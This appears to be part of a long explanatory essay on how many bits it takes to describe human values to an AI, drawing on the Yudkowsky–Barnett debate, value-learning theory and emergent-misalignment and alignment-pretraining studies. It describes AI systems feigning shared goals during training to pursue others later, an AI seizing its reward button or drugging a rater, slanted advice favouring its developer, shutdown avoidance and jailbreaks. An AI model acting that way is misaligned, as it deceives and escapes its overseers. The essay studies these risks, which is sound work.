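| Olmo3 32B | Mathematics | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | Mathematics | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3 7B | Mathematics | 5 million bits | its best, 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B | Instructions | 25 million bits | its best, 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | 50 billion bits | its best, 58.4% |

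Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. Adapting the largest model to solve 72.2 per cent took 4,358 bits, which would fit in about 545 characters of plain text. Pretraining made this possible. When the researchers started from a version of Olmo3 7B with random weights, no program they tried solved more than 1.1 per cent.

Gaining the last few points, from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent, took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3's best result in mathematics took a program of 50 billion bits. The model's weights take up about 48 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, so a description that long is no shorter than a whole new model.

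After post-training, the models scored higher on mathematics and instruction following, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The information has moved into the weights, which are not counted in the description length under this definition. Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included the training examples for both tests.

None of these tasks is a moral one, and two features of the definition make it hard to apply the result to values. First, it needs a scoring function, which is easy to get for mathematics because the problems have right answers, but for values the scoring function is what people are trying to describe. Second, it averages the score over typical inputs, while the safety of maximising a proxy depends on its being close on every outcome. A program could score 99 per cent and still rate a few strange outcomes far too high,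 so a low task complexity would show only that a short program can draw common sense from a model.

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, goes further and makes the language model itself the machine that runs the programs. A model picks each word or part of a word partly at random, so one can treat the random bits as a program and count how many are needed to force the model to produce a given text. For a model that answers without reasoning first, this count is within two bits of −log₂ P, where P is the probability that the model produces the text. A prompt that raises P from 1/1,024 to 1/2 is worth 9 bits. For models that reason first, Pass adds the logarithm of the amount of reasoning to the count, so a prompt is also worth more if it reduces the reasoning needed.

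The measure could be applied to moral judgments, although Pass's own experiment again uses school mathematics. Suppose a person gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts on moral cases. A reader who knows nothing about people needs 1,000 bits to record the verdicts. If a model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of the person's verdicts, each takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the whole list takes about 152. But a verdict to which the model assigns only 1 per cent takes about 6.6 bits. Fifty of those would take more than twice as many bits as the other 950 together, so most of the description would record cases where the model is confidently wrong.

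A language model used this way already contains knowledge of people, so the fact that a short description is enough for it is not evidence against complexity of value, though it does show how much of the work a developer can now skip.

### What a written constitution leaves out

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It explains in plain English how Claude should act and why, and Anthropic uses it in training. Suppose it has 25,000 words, or about 150,000 characters. Stored as plain text, that is 1.2 million bits. A good language model can predict English well enough to compress it to roughly one bit per character, which would reduce the constitution to 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. That is eleven times Yudkowsky's placeholder of 13,333 bits and well inside his range. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude, but the weights of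 SmolLM3, a small model, take up 320,000 times as many bits as the compressed constitution. The word count could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the comparison much.

The text is this short because it relies on what its reader already knows. Under the constitution, for example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight. The text cannot list every appropriate form of oversight, or everything that would undermine it in a hospital or a bank, so Claude has to make those judgments from what it learned in training. Safety should also "generally" come before Claude's other aims when they conflict, and Claude has to work out the exceptions. The constitution mostly gives reasons instead of rules, which makes it shorter than a full rulebook but requires more of the reader. It also requires a reader that knows English, without which its 150,000 symbols would be meaningless.

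The figure of 150,000 bits is an upper bound on what Anthropic has to add only if the model fills the gaps in the constitution as Anthropic would. Anthropic also trains Claude on much else, and that training adds more bits. The constitution also describes how one company wants an AI to behave, which is narrower than everything people value.

### Where models' moral judgments go wrong

Some evidence suggests that models hold moral distinctions in a form that a small addition can access. A reward model is often a language model with a small component on top, sometimes a single layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. If that state is 4,096 numbers, the layer has about 4,096 weights, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Developers usually adjust the rest of the network as well, so the layer is not the whole description. Researchers have also pushed one model's moral judgments towards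 different schools of ethics by altering its internal activity as it ran. But if short messages can turn a model towards either of two rival schools, someone still has to choose between them.

According to Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, AI systems in 2019 were so poor that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach, but training models to follow instructions changed that. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most models gave the common-sense answer in clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. In ambiguous cases, such as whether to tell a white lie, most were uncertain, but a few large commercial models shared the same clear preferences. Uncertainty seems reasonable where people disagree, but shared confidence is more worrying because comparing those models with each other would not reveal a mistake.

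Language models show a consistent tilt on questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few broad kinds. In results from November 2025, most models gave more weight than people do to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline than its smaller ones. That counts against the idea that scale alone will close the gap, though the cause may be post-training rather than a lack of knowledge. A consistent tilt at least takes few bits to correct, because one instruction can cover thousands of cases, while irregular mistakes would each need their own bits.

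Correcting a model's tilt also requires choosing whose judgments it should match. A Scientific American article on chatbots' moral advice reports earlier findings that language models agree less with people outside the West. It also quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of the research, who doubts that the average opinion of crowd workers making quick judgments is more reliable than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Even if a model can imitate the crowd workers and Appiah equally well, the developer still has to choose between them.

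## Does a short description help if the system must also want what it describes?

Yudkowsky's main reply to Barnett is that the bits are in the wrong part of the system. A world model represents what is true and predicts what will happen, while preferences determine which outcomes the system steers towards. A model that predicts how people would judge an outcome has a description of human values in its world model. It may still have quite different preferences, just as a con artist can understand what a victim cares about without caring about it.

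Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 in the comments on Barnett's post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that it would be difficult to get even one chosen bit into an AI's preferences, and that complexity makes this harder because it requires so many bits. On this view, good prediction does not remove the difficulty. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared the distinction between predicting and preferring to David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

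### Why beliefs might be easier to get right

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022, explains why training might produce true beliefs more reliably than good preferences. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it can't correct a wrong preference if the system still does what its developers want on every training case. Yudkowsky's example is again human evolution. Evolution selected humans only for reproduction, but they went on to invent contraception and land on the Moon, so their abilities carried over to new situations much better than the goal of reproducing did.

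Defenders of this view add that good reasoning is useful in every field. A reasoning fault that causes a system to make mistakes in economics will probably cause mistakes in astrophysics too, whereas a system can lack kindness and still be good at both. Developers can therefore give a system some sound habits of reasoning and let it work out the rest, but they cannot do the same for preferences.

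Critics reply that developers decide what training penalises. They could fill half the training set with moral cases and penalise a bad action as heavily as a bad prediction. The feedback would also become more detailed as the model improved. For example, a model that had learned never to lie would lose points for telling a murderer where the victim is hiding. Defenders answer that training can only penalise behaviour. A model that wants something unrelated, and believes that pleasing its developers will help it get what it wants, scores as well as a model that shares their aims. This seems right, but it's a narrower claim than the original one. Training can correct any wrong preference that shows up in the behaviour it grades, so the problem is limited to preferences that don't show up until later.

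How much a description's length matters also depends on how much control developers have over what the system wants. One commenter noted that if they had none, even a simple goal would almost never come up by chance. A particular 100-bit goal would appear one time in 2^100, so a longer description could hardly make things worse. With perfect control, length would hardly matter either, because developers could just enter the bits. Length matters when control is partial. If, for illustration, each bit went in correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, a 100-bit description would arrive intact about 90 per cent of the time, but one of 13,333 bits, Yudkowsky's placeholder, would do so only about one time in 620,000.

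### Pointing at a model that already knows

Barnett answers that a pointer can be short even if the thing it points to is long. If developers have an explicit function that rates outcomes as people would, the AI only has to care about that function. *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar idea, in which an AI aims to cooperate with people before it has a full description of what they want. Its own goal could then be much simpler than theirs.

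A commenter on Barnett's post described his proposal as code that calls GPT and asks it what's good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Another participant replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. That program would also be short, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's supporters answered that the person on the phone would be slow, lack context, and be less intelligent than the system asking, while a language model built into the AI could use everything the AI knows. They are right that the language model would be a much better adviser. But neither program makes the AI want to follow the advice, so a short pointer to what's good isn't enough by itself.

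In 2024 Yudkowsky objected that a value function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that wants high ratings could drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and simpler AI tools could help them check.

Another commenter used an analogy from biology. A researcher wants a cell line that will grow into good meat in a vat, which requires about 500 particular gene variants. Someone then publishes a program that scores genomes on how well they would do this. The right genome now has a short description, but the researcher still can't get the variants into a cell. Description length always depends on what has to use the description, which here is the process that makes the cell and for an AI is the training process. Critics of the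 analogy say that AI developers are better placed than the researcher, because they have several plausible ways to steer a model using concepts it has already learned.

The optimists' best argument is that language models came to understand a good deal about human values while they were still too weak to be lethal, so developers can use that understanding as a target for training. An AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, and people used to worry that any AI clever enough to understand them would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he and his colleagues had not expected GPT-4. The commenter who made the argument also warned that a model could meet the target because it cares, because it is deceiving its trainers, or because it does what they ask without caring either way.

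Some participants asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Barnett reviewed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* a year later and stressed that language models usually do what users mean, rather than just understanding it. One commenter suggested practical tests for knowing and caring. A system knows what is right if it acts well when given a suitable incentive, and it cares about what is right if it acts well in whatever situations people can actually put it in. Language models often pass the second test, but no test can cover the situation Yudkowsky worries about most, in which an AI could overpower its developers.

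### The simplest goal that fits the training

Another comment on the same post restates the problem in terms of conditional complexity. On this view, the length of a pointer to human values matters only relative to the length of pointers to other goals that fit the training equally well. Nearly all the complexity is in the world model, so as that model improves, the wrong goals become easier to point to along with the right ones.

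Suppose, using invented numbers, that "what people value" takes 40 bits to pick out given the world model, and "what graders approve" takes 35. A simplicity prior, which is a starting bias towards short descriptions, halves a goal's weight for each extra bit, so it favours the graders' approval by 2^5, or 32 to 1. Then suppose the system trains on ten cases where the two goals call for different actions, and each case favours "what people value" by 2 to 1. This multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, making them 32 to 1 in favour of what people value. The odds would not change with a million more cases on which the two goals agree, or with a better world model that shortened both descriptions by 20 bits.

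The ten cases can't come from ordinary grading. If graders provide the reward, "what graders approve" fits every case, and any case where it differs from the intended goal counts in its favour. *AGI Ruin* argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. Developers therefore need cases where they know the right answer and the graders would have missed it.

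The commenter also worries about AIs that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Almost any long-term goal could lead an AI to behave well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. To continue the illustration, suppose each such goal takes 50 bits, but there are 2^20 of them, or about a million. Their combined weight is 2^−30, which is 1,024 times the weight of "what people value". Training cases wouldn't reduce this advantage, because an AI that is pretending does whatever training rewards. The conclusion depends on how many such goals there are and how long their descriptions are, and nobody has measured either. Training a neural network also doesn't select goals by exact program length, and the commenter accepts that the order in which a network learns things can affect the result.

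### Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

Even a system that tried to learn values from human behaviour would need more than a preference for simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), model a person as two functions. The reward function R determines what the person wants, and the planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same π.

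Consider someone who leaves an umbrella at home and gets soaked. The sensible explanation is that this person wants to stay dry and is forgetful. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three degenerate explanations that fit just as well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what he or she does at every moment.
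- The person hates doing all of these things, and always picks the worst available action.

All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any pair (p, R) yields π when one applies p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few lines of code, so it comes close to that minimum. The sensible pair must also contain information about which actions were mistakes, so Mindermann and Armstrong expect it to be longer. The sensible pair also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans backwards. This mirror image predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly more complex, but an AI that adopted its reward function would aim for what the person most wants to avoid. More observation wouldn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

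The argument isn't fully rigorous, since it depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. Critics also argue that the sensible pair may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because human behaviour comes from something like values and a planner. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. This objection is fair, but it does little to rule out the mirror image, which would still be only a few bits longer than the sensible pair.

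Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Language models are trained on a huge number of such judgments, so K(assumptions | model) may well be small. But someone still has to tell the system to treat those judgments as a guide to what people want, and not just as behaviour to predict.

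### Small changes with broad effects

Experiments on language models can test how easily training changes what they seem to want. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the apparent motive for writing the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

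The change can also be small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect across model families and sizes, even when researchers train only a single rank-1 adapter. The adapter multiplies two lists of numbers together and adds the result to one of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the two lists contain 8,192 numbers in total, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. That is a little less than the 150,000 bits estimated above for Anthropic's compressed constitution. A change of this size seems to be enough to upset preferences, or at least the behaviour that reveals them.

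Training a model to write bad code can make it behave badly in other areas too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one kind of training data. They found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and left the model better behaved in general. We would expect this if "behave badly" is a simpler change than "behave badly in this one area", since an exception takes extra bits. But a failed search on one model is weak evidence, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the explanation contested. It also reports that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

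The damage may be as easy to repair as it is to cause. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers could misalign and realign models repeatedly once they had evened out the lengths of the responses in the training data. Before that, a few good examples had seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately and for good, but much of this effect depended on response length. These results suggest that good behaviour is easy to instil and to undo, which is not very reassuring, because a developer needs it to last.

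Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with Betley's co-author Owain Evans, raises the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which good behaviour learned through narrow training also spreads to other situations. But Evans has also found apparent loyalties that users would not expect. Claude gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting when a user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

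Jailbreaks, messages that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse, show that a short message can be enough to disrupt trained behaviour. Some people also take them as proof that models don't really care about their rules, but they are weaker evidence about preferences. Some jailbreaks mislead the model about the situation, and con artists get decent people to do harmful things in the same way.

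### Training that aims at good preferences

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 per cent of the data, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. All four models then answered questions that offered an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

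| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, topics covered by synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also helped on topics that the synthetic documents did not cover, and the difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. The documents ran to billions of tokens, which is not a short message, but other language models wrote them from 2,671 questions, so the developers themselves contributed far less.

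This is good evidence that a tendency to choose well is easy to set. The bad examples had little effect, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the tendency was not especially easy to upset here. However, Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so Yudkowsky could reply that the synthetic documents changed the model's beliefs about AI assistants. But if a model acts by predicting what an assistant would do, such a belief has much of the same effect as a preference.
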